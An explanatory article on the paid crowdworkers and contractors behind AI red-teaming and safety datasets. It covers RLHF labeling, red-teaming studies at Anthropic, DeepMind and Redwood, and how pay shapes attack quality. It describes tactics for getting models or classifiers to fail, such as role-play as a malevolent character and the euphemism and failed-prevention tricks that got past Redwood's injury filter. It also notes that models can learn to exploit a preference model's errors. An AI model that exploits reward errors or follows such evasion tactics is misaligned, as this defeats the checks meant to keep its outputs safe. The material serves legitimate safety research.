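# Contractors and crowdworkers in AI red-teaming and safety datasets

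## Who does the paid work, and what they produce

In AI research, red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave so that its developers can record the failure and train against it. A safety dataset collects these attempts, or people's judgments about which model outputs are harmful. Companies and research groups pay outsiders to produce much of this data. Some take short tasks on open platforms, others work by the hour for months, and a few are doctors or other professionals who cost ten times as much. A much smaller research team decides what to ask them and how to interpret the answers.

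The same workers often write text used to train a model and then provide the judgments researchers use to check whether the training worked. A misunderstanding among the workers can therefore affect both the model and the test that should have caught it.

### How paid judgments train a chat model

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment. That training does not push the model to do what a user asks, and it will continue an insult as readily as a recipe. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step version that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

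Contractors first wrote demonstrations, which were good answers to prompts (the requests that users type), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. This step used about 13,000 prompts.

Next, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the preference model (also called a reward model), which gives each answer to a prompt a single number as a score. If the preferred answer of a pair has score a and the rejected one has score b, training minimizes −log σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores then gives the predicted probability that a labeler would prefer one answer to the other, which is 50% for a gap of zero, about 73% for a gap of one and about 88% for a gap of two. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs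 and a ranking of nine contains 36, so about forty people supplied at least nearly 200,000 comparisons.

The last step uses no human labels. The model answers more prompts, the preference model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to produce answers that score higher. A penalty keeps the model close to how it was after training on the demonstrations, because otherwise it would learn to exploit the preference model's mistakes. The InstructGPT preference models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group only about 70% of the time, though two contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the method passes on the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

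How a dataset covers harm depends on which prompts the researchers choose and what they ask labelers to judge. The InstructGPT team prioritized helpfulness when collecting training data, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, but told labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to an AI assistant and try to make it say harmful things. At each turn, workers saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model that gives harmful replies low scores. They used its scores as the reward in RLHF, and also to rank sixteen candidate replies and keep the two least harmful. They also trained the model on helpfulness, since an assistant can be harmless simply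 by refusing everything.

For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained a classifier to block any story continuation in which someone gets hurt. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, and this one was separate from the text generator, which they left unchanged. Contractors wrote passages with injuries that the classifier missed. The researchers added those passages, correctly labeled, to its training data and retrained it, and the contractors then attacked the new version. This repeated process is called adversarial training.

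### Attacks, labels and comparisons

An attack is an input written to make a model fail. For example, a red-teamer might tell a chatbot that he is a landlord and ask for a letter that will scare an elderly tenant into leaving before her lease ends. If the chatbot writes the letter, the transcript records a failure. Researchers also use the broader term adversarial example, which includes inputs that fool a classifier. A contractor testing a classifier meant to detect injuries might submit, "'Count them again,' said the nurse, and this time he got to nine." A reader understands that a finger is gone, but a classifier that has learned to react to knives and blood may miss this.

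A label is a judgment about one item. Here, an annotator is any paid person who labels text. For example, an annotator might read a landlord's letter and mark it harmful, or read a nurse's line and mark it as an injury.

A comparison is a choice between two answers to the same input. Suppose the chatbot offers the landlord two replies, a flat refusal and a polite letter that falsely hints that the city may condemn the building. An annotator asked to pick the more helpful reply might well choose the letter, but would choose the refusal if asked for the less harmful one. Choosing the better answer produces a preference label, while choosing the less harmful one produces a harmlessness label. Simply judging an answer harmful also produces a harmlessness label. A set of comparisons means little unless the reader knows which question the annotators were asked.

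One session can produce an attack, comparisons and a label. In the Anthropic study, each conversation was an attack, each turn produced a comparison, and the worker's final rating of the attack's success, from 0 to 4, was a label.

Developers still buy comparisons, labels and attacks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the published account of the model's testing) has a section on crowd workers. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks the wording of platforms' policies, reproduces a passage from the card that lists their tasks as "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing."

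### Crowdworkers, contractors, vendor staff and specialists

The people who do these tasks differ in who finds them, who tells them what to do and how long they stay.

Crowdworkers sign up with an open platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific and pick tasks from a list. The researchers set filters and write a task page, and may never communicate with the workers directly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of how people label text with a language model's help, recruited Prolific workers who lived in the United States or Britain, spoke English as a first language, and had some college education and an approval rating of at least 95%. It paid them $12 an hour. A crowdworker's involvement can last minutes, though on some projects a core group keeps coming back.

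Contractors work by the hour or by the project and usually stay for weeks or months, which leaves time to teach them the work. The InstructGPT researchers chose their contractors with a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answers questions using a web browser, researchers gave candidates a paid trial of a few hours, checked the results by hand, and supplied a video along with the written instructions.

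Vendor staff do similar work, but a labeling vendor such as Scale or Surge AI recruits and pays them, and passes on the researchers' instructions through its managers or software. The vendor may also check the work. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, Scale gave freelancers some items on which several trusted labelers had already agreed, and kept a running estimate of how far to trust each freelancer. Because the vendor handles staffing, the researchers may not know how long any one person stays.

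Projects hire specialists when judging the content takes training that most people lack. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of false medical statements by language models, first used employees and collaborators as labelers, including some medical students and medical experts. The study then paid 21 other medical experts $130 an hour to adjudicate. They were hired through Prolific, which has a pool of domain experts as well as its general pool of crowdworkers, and their engagement was as short as a crowdworker's might be.

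These categories overlap, and most projects mix them. *WebGPT* got about a quarter of its data from ten contractors on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and the rest from 46 people at Surge AI. Redwood hired through Upwork, Surge and a Facebook post, and its own staff labeled snippets when the work fell behind. Anthropic has come to rely more on intermediaries. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their alignment data, notes that the company mainly used Mechanical Turk workers for its 2022 RLHF work and later added people from Upwork. By the time of Claude 3, in 2024, Anthropic wrote that outside platforms were "responsible for engaging and managing data workers".

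### Who decides, and who supplies

The research team controls the question, the definition, the interface and the audit, whoever the workers are. In Redwood's project, for example, the researchers picked "no injuries" as an arbitrary goal, simple enough that non-experts could recognize a failure. They wrote the definition, which required an injury to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and gave everyone on the job a document covering edge cases. They also built the labeling website, set the answers that labelers had to match on ten snippets, and audited some of the later work.

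The labelers judged about 100,000 snippets to test the classifier. The researchers estimated that the filtered system let an injury through about three times in 100,000, and measuring a failure that rare by random sampling requires labels on roughly 100,000 snippets. Each version of the classifier missed two or three injuries in the whole set, which is too few to tell which version was best.

Ganguli and colleagues wanted variety as well as volume, so their instructions listed a few example topics, asked for creativity and left "harmful" undefined. Each worker decided what counted as harmful. Bai and colleagues, writing about Anthropic's RLHF work in the same year, mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets this approach as treating the workers as a source of evidence about what is helpful or harmful, and contrasts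 it with InstructGPT. The researchers still choose to leave a definition open, and that choice changes what the resulting labels mean.

Four projects give an idea of the proportions.

| Project | Research side | Workers | What the workers produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming study (Ganguli and colleagues) | Anthropic, 36 authors | 324 crowdworkers | 38,961 attacks |
| Injury classifier (Ziegler and colleagues) | Redwood Research, 12 authors | Over 100 labelers | Labels on 166,210 training snippets and 100,033 test snippets |
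| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | OpenAI, 20 authors | About 40 contractors | Demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, rankings for 33,000 |
| *WebGPT* | OpenAI | 56 contractors | Demonstrations and comparisons |

The headcounts flatter both sides. Only 11 of the 36 Anthropic authors count as core contributors. Among the workers, a minority did most of the work everywhere that the researchers reported it. Around 50 of the 324 red-teamers wrote about 80% of the attacks, which comes to some 600 apiece, against fewer than 30 for each of the others. At Redwood 25 labelers gave more than 95% of the labels, and the top five *WebGPT* contractors provided about half of that project's data. A reader who takes "324 crowdworkers" as a measure of how many different minds attacked the model will be off by a good deal. (Ganguli and colleagues did rerun their main analysis with the prolific workers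 accounted for, and the results held.)

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of language technology papers from 2018 to 2025, found that authors often report where they recruited annotators and how much was annotated, but much less often report whether they trained the annotators or what they paid them.

The projects in the table date from 2021 and 2022, and the work has since grown far beyond their scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. They generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. Researchers can read only samples at that volume, so they rely heavily on the instructions given to workers and the checks on their work.

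How far a safety result can rely on this labor also depends on what the workers are able to judge. Most adults can recognize a slur, but Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether the people who asked their assistant for bomb-making instructions understood weapons well enough to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. When the researchers informally attacked their own models, they also found a kind of attack that was missing from the released dataset, in which the attacker asks the model to play a malevolent character. Some parts of a safety result may therefore need evidence beyond the workers' attacks and judgments.

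## Instructions for writing attacks

Researchers decide how much to tell red-teamers about the failures they want. An open-ended instruction asks people to make the model behave badly on any subject they choose. A rule-directed instruction asks for a conversation in which the model breaks one named rule, such as a ban on financial advice. Software assembles a parameterized instruction from settings such as the rule to break, the group of people to target and the kind of user to imitate.

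If two workers attack the same chatbot with an open-ended instruction, one might ask it to insult his former boss and the other might ask how to cheat on a drug test. With a rule-directed instruction, both would try to talk it into picking shares for them. With a parameterized instruction, the first might have to get the chatbot to express a stereotype about Black women while posing as someone who wants entertainment, and the second a stereotype about Asian men while posing as someone looking up facts.

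Coverage is the share of a model's possible failures that an exercise finds. Nobody has a full list of those failures, so researchers usually compare their results with a published taxonomy of harms, another team's dataset or complaints from real users.

### Anthropic's open-ended study

Ganguli and colleagues told crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly." They suggested a few topics and asked workers to avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic per conversation and write a short description of the planned attack before starting. They also warned workers of upsetting content and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate.

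Workers then typed whatever they liked to the assistant. The researchers asked for four turns, and most conversations had between one and four. Each paid task consisted of five conversations, usually on five different topics. At each turn the attacker chose between two replies, which gave them two chances at a harmful one, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. If a model gives a harmful reply 10% of the time and its replies are independent, four turns with one reply each would produce at least one harmful reply in 34% of conversations, and four turns with two replies each would do so in 57%. The study therefore probably made its models look worse than they would to an ordinary user, who sees one reply.

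Workers attacked twelve models through the same chat window. The models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), with four versions of each size. The plain version had one sample conversation at the start of its input, and the prompted version had fourteen that showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third version used rejection sampling, which picked the two least harmful of sixteen replies, and the fourth was the RLHF model. The researchers assigned workers to models at random without telling them which one they had, so the best attackers could not all choose the weakest model. The largest prompted model received 17,739 attacks because the researchers trained the preference model on them, and the others received between about 1,150 and 3,100 each.

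Workers rated about 35% of their attacks successful. That figure is rough, because other people who read some of the same conversations often disagreed about which attacks had worked. Most ratings on the scale from 0 to 4 were near one end or the other, with more near 0.

The study's main result is that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. This result is based on the preference model's score for the worst reply in each conversation. RLHF had trained the models to raise that score, so they could do well partly by learning what the preference model rated highly, which weakens the result. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. Both measures showed that rejection sampling made models hard to attack, although Ganguli and colleagues thought this was because such models tended to give evasive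 answers.

Both measures also showed little difference between the plain and prompted models. This surprised the researchers, because the fourteen sample conversations had made a model less toxic in their earlier tests with a fixed list of inputs. They suggested that the fixed inputs may have been less adversarial than people in a live conversation, which would be a good reason to pay people to write attacks.

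All 324 workers lived in the United States, and 307 of them came from Mechanical Turk. Of the 115 who answered a survey about themselves, about two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share, and none gave an age under 25.

The researchers asked reviewers to tag 1,000 of the conversations with up to two of twenty topics. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but nonviolent behavior such as lying and cheating. Among these five, attacks about lying and cheating succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Self-harm, terrorism and child abuse were less common. Reviewers also often used the tag "Other", so workers were finding subjects that weren't on the researchers' list. A fair amount of the dataset was repetitive, because some workers reused one template with different words to finish faster.

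The workers also missed a kind of attack. Part of the models' training data was Python code, but the researchers saw no attacks on the ability to write code, such as a request for a program that knocks a website offline. This is weaker evidence that such attacks are rare than the total of 38,961 attacks suggests, because about 50 people wrote most of them. A common rule of thumb is that if none of n independent trials shows something, its true rate is probably below 3/n. Treating each attack as an independent trial gives a limit of one in 13,000. Counting people instead gives 3/324, so nearly one person in a hundred might have thought of attacking code and the study could still have missed it.

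Ganguli and colleagues considered mentioning code in the instructions but decided against it to avoid narrowing people's ideas. They wrote that it was "unclear how to strike the right balance." A hint might also have led workers to the role-play attacks that only staff had found. However, no instructions would have given workers the knowledge to judge answers about bombs and drugs.

### Sparrow's rules

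Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind question-answering chatbot that could search the web for evidence. Their starting model rarely said anything harmful unless attacked, so they based the harm rules on published research about harmful language instead of on failures they had seen. They kept each rule short enough to understand by itself, because workers got a different rule with each conversation.

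The task page for Sparrow showed the worker one rule and asked them to choose a topic on which the chatbot might break it, hold a reasonable conversation and try to steer the chatbot into breaking the rule. The worker then marked on a five-point scale whether it had done so. The final version of Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations. Even if the models were the same, this rate would not be comparable with the 35% in Anthropic's study, because Anthropic's workers could pick whichever harm seemed easiest.

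Assigning rules also let the researchers decide how to divide the workers' effort. They collected 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions and only 284 for the rule against sexual aggression, because they limited how much harmful material each worker would see. Training did not make Sparrow more resistant to attacks on five rules, including those on stereotypes, insults and medical advice, and the researchers suggested that this was partly because they had less data on those rules.

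Glaese and colleagues also compared instructions directly. Workers held 1,078 conversations with the model that Sparrow started from, and in some of these the model had a deliberately less safe prompt. In 538 conversations, the worker's task was to break one specific rule. In the other 540, it was to break a general rule against any statement "that could be considered harmful," and the instructions listed the specific rules as examples. Other raters then judged each conversation against every rule.

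Workers given a specific rule were more likely to get the model to break it than workers given the general rule. This is partly because workers who can choose any harm will spend most conversations on other ones. But workers with the general rule also seldom seem to have thought of testing the rule against financial advice, although it was on the list they were shown. So even if Anthropic had added code to its sample topics, it might still have received few attacks about code.

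Under the general rule, at least 19 conversations contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered. That is between 3% and 4% of the group, whose size the paper gives as 540 in one place and 566 in another. All 19 fell into two categories of an existing taxonomy, misinformation and information hazards (such as leaks of private information). The researchers had used the same taxonomy to choose their rules but had not included information hazards. The workers found a gap in the rules that the researchers might also have found by using the taxonomy more thoroughly.

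Specific rules also produced more useful training data. Glaese and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same rule-directed conversations, one that received the text of a rule and one that only labeled conversations safe or unsafe. The classifier given the rule was much better at predicting whether the chatbot had broken any rule, and it needed fewer examples.

### STAR's generated briefs

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had software write each red-teamer's brief. It filled a template with random values for up to five settings:

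- the rule to break, taken from a company's content policy
- how hard to push (low, medium or high)
- a kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information or entertainment
- a topic, which the worker chose before starting
- for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both

In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a Google DeepMind model under these briefs. The conversations averaged about 16 turns.

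Because the software chose the settings at random, the researchers could compare them. They found that treating race and gender separately did not fully explain when the model produced hate speech or stereotypes. The model was more likely to repeat stereotypes about some groups of women of color than about white men. An open-ended dataset could easily have too few attacks on any one such group to show this.

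The project also tested whether the attackers' identity mattered, using a method it calls demographic matching. It recruited workers so that members of the targeted group wrote half the attacks on that group and outsiders wrote the other half. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Matching made more difference to the judging. Members of the targeted group who read the conversations said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%, which fit its figures for the separate rules much better. Nearly all of the gap came from hate speech, which members flagged in 50% of cases and outsiders in about 40%. The difference for stereotypes was small and not statistically significant. STAR also gave conversations on medical rules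 to medical professionals, and those on public debate to professional fact-checkers.

Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-step scale and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations, then added a third rating and explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings. Arbitrators usually found something to accept in both views, and their explanations showed where the rules were vague. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a short story in which characters face racism "promotes" racism.

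Weidinger and colleagues say that parameterized briefs give more detailed results "at no increased cost," but they do not compare costs with another design. STAR's workers spent 1,614 hours attacking and 1,622 hours judging, or about 23 minutes of paid time per conversation. Anthropic's workers completed at least ten conversations an hour, or six minutes or less for each. Most of this difference is probably due to STAR's longer conversations and its use of separate paid workers to judge every one, rather than to the briefs.

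Random settings let a team run extra analyses on conversations it has already paid for, but the STAR paper acknowledges that this has a limit. A team that wants 100 conversations for each combination of four races and two genders needs 800. Comparing three levels of pushing within each combination raises that to 2,400, and adding ten kinds of use raises it to 24,000, nearly three times what STAR collected. The researchers also thought that a worker could keep only about five settings in mind.

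### Whether a stricter brief covers more

To check STAR's coverage, Weidinger and colleagues compared it with two earlier red-teaming datasets, one from Anthropic and one from a public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2023. They also compared it with real conversations that users of a proprietary system had flagged because the model did something undesirable. They converted every conversation into numbers that represent its content, placed them all on a two-dimensional map and divided the map into 20 clusters. Five of the clusters show how much the exercises differed in focus.

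| Cluster | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Gender and race bias | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
| Account passwords and security, stories | 9 | 476 | 10 | 83 |
| Advice and recommendations | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |
| Software and image analysis | 1 | 11 | 0 | 426 |
| All 20 clusters | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |

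STAR's conversations followed its briefs, and its largest clusters concern bias, racism and medicine. Anthropic's workers chose their own topics and concentrated on crime, malicious requests and sexual stories. STAR's abstract says that the method improves coverage, but the counts do not show a wider spread. The four largest clusters hold 66% of STAR's conversations, 62% of Anthropic's and 52% of DEF CON's. The paper's discussion claims only that open-ended instructions did not produce broader coverage than structured ones, which is consistent with these numbers.

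The last two clusters in the table hold 44% of the conversations that users flagged and about 1% of each red-teaming dataset. Some of that gap has little to do with safety, since people also flag a chatbot for bad restaurant advice or for refusing a harmless request, and STAR's workers could not upload files as real users can. The map may also group conversations partly by style, and the three exercises used different models and workers, so the differences between them cannot be attributed to instructions alone. But none of the three exercises covered much of what users complained about, and stricter instructions did not fix this.

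Strict instructions sometimes catch failures that nobody assigned. In STAR, attackers from the targeted group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and any rule in 41%. For attackers outside the group, the figures were 29% and 35%. So 15% of the first group's conversations and 6% of the second's broke only rules that weren't assigned. Those rules were still part of the company's policy, which the researchers already had.

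Since then, most human red-teaming exercises have specified in advance which harms to target. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 used people and the rest automated the attacks. Of the 26 human exercises they sorted by target, 21 gave specific categories of harm and five left the target open. Fifteen of the 21 date from 2025 or 2026.

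Feffer and colleagues also tested instructions experimentally, but used a language model instead of people to write the attacks. They took the instructions from five real human exercises, including Anthropic's, and rewrote each for three areas of harm at three levels of detail. The least detailed version named only an area, such as physical harm, and the most detailed named a particular act within it. That made 45 sets of instructions, and the attacking model used each to write 100 attacks on each of five target models. Another model judged the answers.

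Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instruction named only a broad area, 16.1% at the middle level of detail and 17.3% at the highest. The differences were larger within individual types of harm. For physical harm, more detailed instructions led to fewer successes, with a steep drop on the best-guarded target, from 14% of the broad attacks to 5% of the detailed ones. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions worked best. A typical change in the area of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model, at 1.31.

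The experiment measured how often attacks worked, not how many kinds of failure they found. A broad instruction lets attackers drift toward the model's weakest defenses, so their success rate can rise while a serious danger goes untested. Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed." Language models may also respond to wording differently from people, and the researchers say they want their simulations to encourage studies with human red-teamers, not replace them.

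Instructions with worked examples led to success 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. There were only five original sets of instructions, so something else about them could explain the difference. *WeAudit* (2025), a paper on helping ordinary users audit generative AI, cites research which found that varied, well-timed examples can give crowdworkers new ideas, although the effect depends on the task and how the examples are presented. If all the examples concern insults, workers will probably write more attacks of that kind.

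A stricter brief covers the harms researchers have already listed more evenly, and it can make people test a rule they would otherwise ignore, but it adds few new harms to the list. Ganguli and colleagues suggested combining a taxonomy with free exploration, and the Sparrow comparison gives a rough idea of what free exploration would find. If a team set aside 500 conversations for a general instruction and did as well as DeepMind's workers, it would get 15 to 20 conversations containing harms outside its rules. User complaints can also reveal harms missing from the list. If STAR's designers had added software to the uses that red-teamers could imitate, the next round of briefs would have directed people to test it.

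## Pay, effort and the quality of adversarial examples

A brief specifies what red-teamers should attack, but it doesn't determine which attacks are worth their effort. Researchers want attacks that expose clear failures and differ from one another. Workers earn money by finishing tasks or by getting attacks past the researchers' checks, and the easiest way to do either may produce attacks of little use.

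Some workers in Anthropic's 2022 study reused one attack with a few words changed, which left repetitive templates in the dataset. Ganguli and colleagues paid people on Mechanical Turk between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which put the pay at or above California's minimum wage of $15. At $8.50 a set, someone who spends six minutes on each conversation earns $17 an hour. Someone who reuses an attack might take three minutes, and would earn $34. This difference accounts for the repetition. The instructions asked for creativity, but a copied attack counted toward the set as much as a new one.

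These template attacks still help compare models, because the researchers assigned models at random and the same template was tried on several. They are less useful as training data, since the fiftieth version of a request probably adds little to the first ten. The total number of attacks also makes the dataset look more varied than it is.

Hourly pay removes the reason to hurry, but also some of the reason to try hard. Ganguli and colleagues paid their 17 Upwork workers $20 an hour, but 17 people are too few to show what difference the wage made. Workers also said they enjoyed the task and wanted to make AI systems less harmful, so money wasn't their only motive. Feffer and colleagues reviewed red-teaming exercises and found incentives ranging from fixed pay and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. Their own experiment couldn't test these incentives because it used language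 models as attackers.

### Redwood's injury classifier

At Redwood, Ziegler and colleagues asked contractors to attack a classifier instead of a chatbot. A language model read three sentences from a piece of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. The classifier then scored the new sentence from 0% to 100% for how likely it was to introduce an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system threw the sentence away and tried again. Injuries stood in for a catastrophe that a future AI system must never cause, and the team hoped to build a filter that would catch every one, whatever text it received. No program could settle whether a sentence contained an injury, so the project needed people to write the attacks and judge them.

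Ziegler and colleagues gave labelers a broad definition of injury. A sentence counted if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness, death and implied injuries also counted. Every version of the classifier missed one sentence in the test set that qualified because a remark about someone's past life suggested that a person had once died.

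The team first trained a classifier on ordinary fan fiction, choosing passages that were more likely than average to contain injuries. It then ran three rounds of adversarial training, each with a different way of producing attacks, and trained each new classifier on all the data labeled so far.

For the first batch, contractors typed a story and its continuation into a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit the text if the score was below 5% and they believed the continuation contained an injury. For the next batch, GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten attacks, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier still accepted. Checking a paraphrase takes much less time than inventing an attack. For the last batch, contractors rewrote existing passages with a special tool.

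| Source of attacks | Snippets in the training set | Share that labelers marked injurious | Genuine attacks (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
| Machine paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | 2,630 |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% | 3,040 |

The paraphrases make up two-thirds of the snippets but only about 40% of the genuine attacks, since rewording a sentence often removed the injury. Labelers disagreed with the writer on more than half of even the handwritten snippets. The harmless snippets still had some use as training data, because they gave the classifier examples of text that came close to describing an injury.

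The rewriting tool gave each contractor a passage that already contained an injury, so they didn't have to invent one. It highlighted in yellow the words that affected the classifier's score most. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements from a second language model, such as "katana" and "scythe" for "sword", sorted by how far each would lower the score. The contractor had to pick replacements that lowered the score without removing the injury.

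Ziegler and colleagues published the history of one rewrite. The 3:27 p.m. version, in which a character expects to search over a hundred bodies in one building, scored 67%. By 3:35 the character's binoculars had become a rifle, the bodies had become "lifeless", and the score was 27%. The score fell to 7% by 3:42, rose to 11% when the writer added a clause by hand, and fell to 0.6% at 3:46. By then the text described "mummified rotting lifeless bodies" in a maze and was barely grammatical.

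### What the contractors wrote

Training on these attacks made the classifier about twice as hard for contractors to fool, but the filter still fell short of what the team had hoped for. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, a retrospective published after the paper, attributes much of the shortfall to the kinds of examples contractors had an incentive to write.

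Contractors read on the task page that the score had to be below 5% and that their own label for the snippet "should still clearly be a Yes." The page showed the score after every edit but gave no similar feedback on how clear the injury was. The team had asked for the lowest possible score that kept the injury, so "of course they pushed as close to the border of injuriousness as they could." In one typical rewrite, a woman has just slit someone's throat, and a companion remarks on how hard she found it. In the new sentence, the woman shrugs and says the companion made it look easy yesterday. The reader can infer that the companion slit someone's throat the day before, but the sentence never describes it.

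Researchers showed contractors how labelers had judged some of their snippets. According to an early draft of the paper, labelers at first answered "yes" to 40% of the tool-assisted rewrites, "unsure" to 30% and "no" to 30%. By the end of the collection, the figures were 70%, 20% and 10%, so contractors learned to write snippets that labelers would accept. But labelers answered "yes" to a faint hint of injury as well as to a stabbing, and the hint was easier to get past the classifier.

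After the paper came out, a member of the team used the same tool to look for a worse example and found one in about 40 minutes. In it, a man abruptly gives several pieces of advice about patrol vehicles and night-time spying, then his eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier scored this at 0.10%, below even the strict threshold of about 0.2% that the team used in its final tests. The paper's appendix includes a similar example, which took a researcher about an hour to find, in which the man's heart explodes. The two examples are better counted as one discovery, because the stories leading up to the deaths are nearly identical.

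The contractors' data left out a kind of failure that someone with the same tool could find in less than an hour, and a classifier can hardly learn to catch failures that are missing from its training data. This doesn't prove that researchers are better attackers than contractors, because the researcher was trying to find an extreme failure and nobody had asked the contractors to do that. Ziegler and colleagues partly attribute the difference to the researchers' different rules of thumb for finding attacks.

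Contractors also reused whatever worked. Surge AI, the labeling vendor that supplied many of them, reported in its own account of the project that euphemisms and double negatives failed against the classifier, but two other tactics got past it. One was to write that something had to happen to prevent an injury, and then that it did not happen. For example, a character must press a button before a crate crushes her legs, and the timer runs out. The other was poetic description, such as "wine-colored wetness" for blood. After finding a tactic, the workers explored variations on it. Surge AI was advertising its services, but the team's account agrees with it on this point. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the project's lead told Filan that contractors had relied on a handful of strategies and that there were almost certainly others.

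Contractors could keep using the same tactics because Redwood Research replaced the classifier only once while they were using the rewriting tool. Redwood concluded that it should have collected attacks in many small batches and retrained the classifier after each, so that each tactic would soon stop working and contractors would have to find a new one.

A follow-up check also suggests that the classifier learned less from these attacks than the doubling implies. At an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it judged more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in a validation set harmless, although labelers had marked most of them injurious. The team blamed the model's size, which was small even for 2022, and the small number of genuine attacks, around 6,000. It also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognizing the style of text made with the tool and rating it slightly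 more likely to be injurious. The garbled prose about mummified bodies makes this plausible. It would also explain why the classifier became harder for the contractors to fool but missed as many injuries in ordinary fan fiction as before.

In the retrospective, the team wrote that its first announcement had been too positive in tone and that it regretted giving a misleading impression. It also added a notice to the original post. The team warned against reading the project as proof that adversarial training fails, since the team's own choices could explain the weak results. One of those choices was the definition of injury. Ziegler told Filan that he wished the team had trained the classifier on a broad definition and tested it on a narrower one, which would have left a margin of safety. Because the team used a single broad definition for both, the classifier had to get even the most ambiguous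 cases right.

The team then moved to simple tasks that a program can check. This let it test ideas much faster than it could with contractors, and a program cannot drift toward borderline cases unless its rule is vague. But Ziegler explained in the same interview that a real catastrophe may be impossible to define in code, and that researchers with a free automatic checker may come to depend on using it far more often than they could consult people.

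### Changing what the work rewards

For *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), published three years before Redwood's project, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook had crowdworkers attack a classifier that detects offensive messages, and retrained it between rounds. Ziegler and colleagues call this the closest earlier work to their own. They note that most earlier projects of this kind chose tasks on which unaided people could easily fool the model. At Redwood, finding failures became slow after the first attacks, so the team built its tool.

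Retraining the classifier reduces what a worker gains by repeating a successful strategy. If he finds that poetic descriptions of blood get past the classifier, he can keep writing them until the researchers retrain it on his first fifty, and then he probably needs another idea. Surge AI wrote that the next phase would be much harder for its own workers because their old strategies would likely fail.

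If contractors are paid per successful attack, the fee also has to rise each round as attacks get harder to find. Redwood's contractors, using the tool, needed 13 minutes per attack against the first classifier and 26 against the last, so a fee of $5 per success would have paid them about $23 an hour at the start and under $12 at the end. With a flat fee, the best attackers may leave just as their work becomes most valuable, and those who stay have more reason to submit borderline cases.

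Paying per success also makes the definition of success important, because if any injury earns the fee, workers will look for the faintest one that labelers accept. Redwood Research suggested rewarding contractors for the most egregious failures instead, which would require someone to judge severity. For the paper, one researcher scored 40 rewrites from 1 to 10, ten for each of four classifiers, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. A team would need to score thousands to set everyone's pay. A bonus for severity might also bring in many extreme injuries, such as exploding hearts, and few of the subtle ones that a filter should also catch. A team could instead reserve some of its budget for attacks unlike those already collected, which would make templates less attractive. These ideas rest on reasoning about incentives, so a team would do well to try them on a small group before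 committing its whole budget.

A research team can only do this if it knows how its workers are paid. Ziegler and colleagues did not have the hourly pay figures because the vendor handled them.

### Minutes per attack

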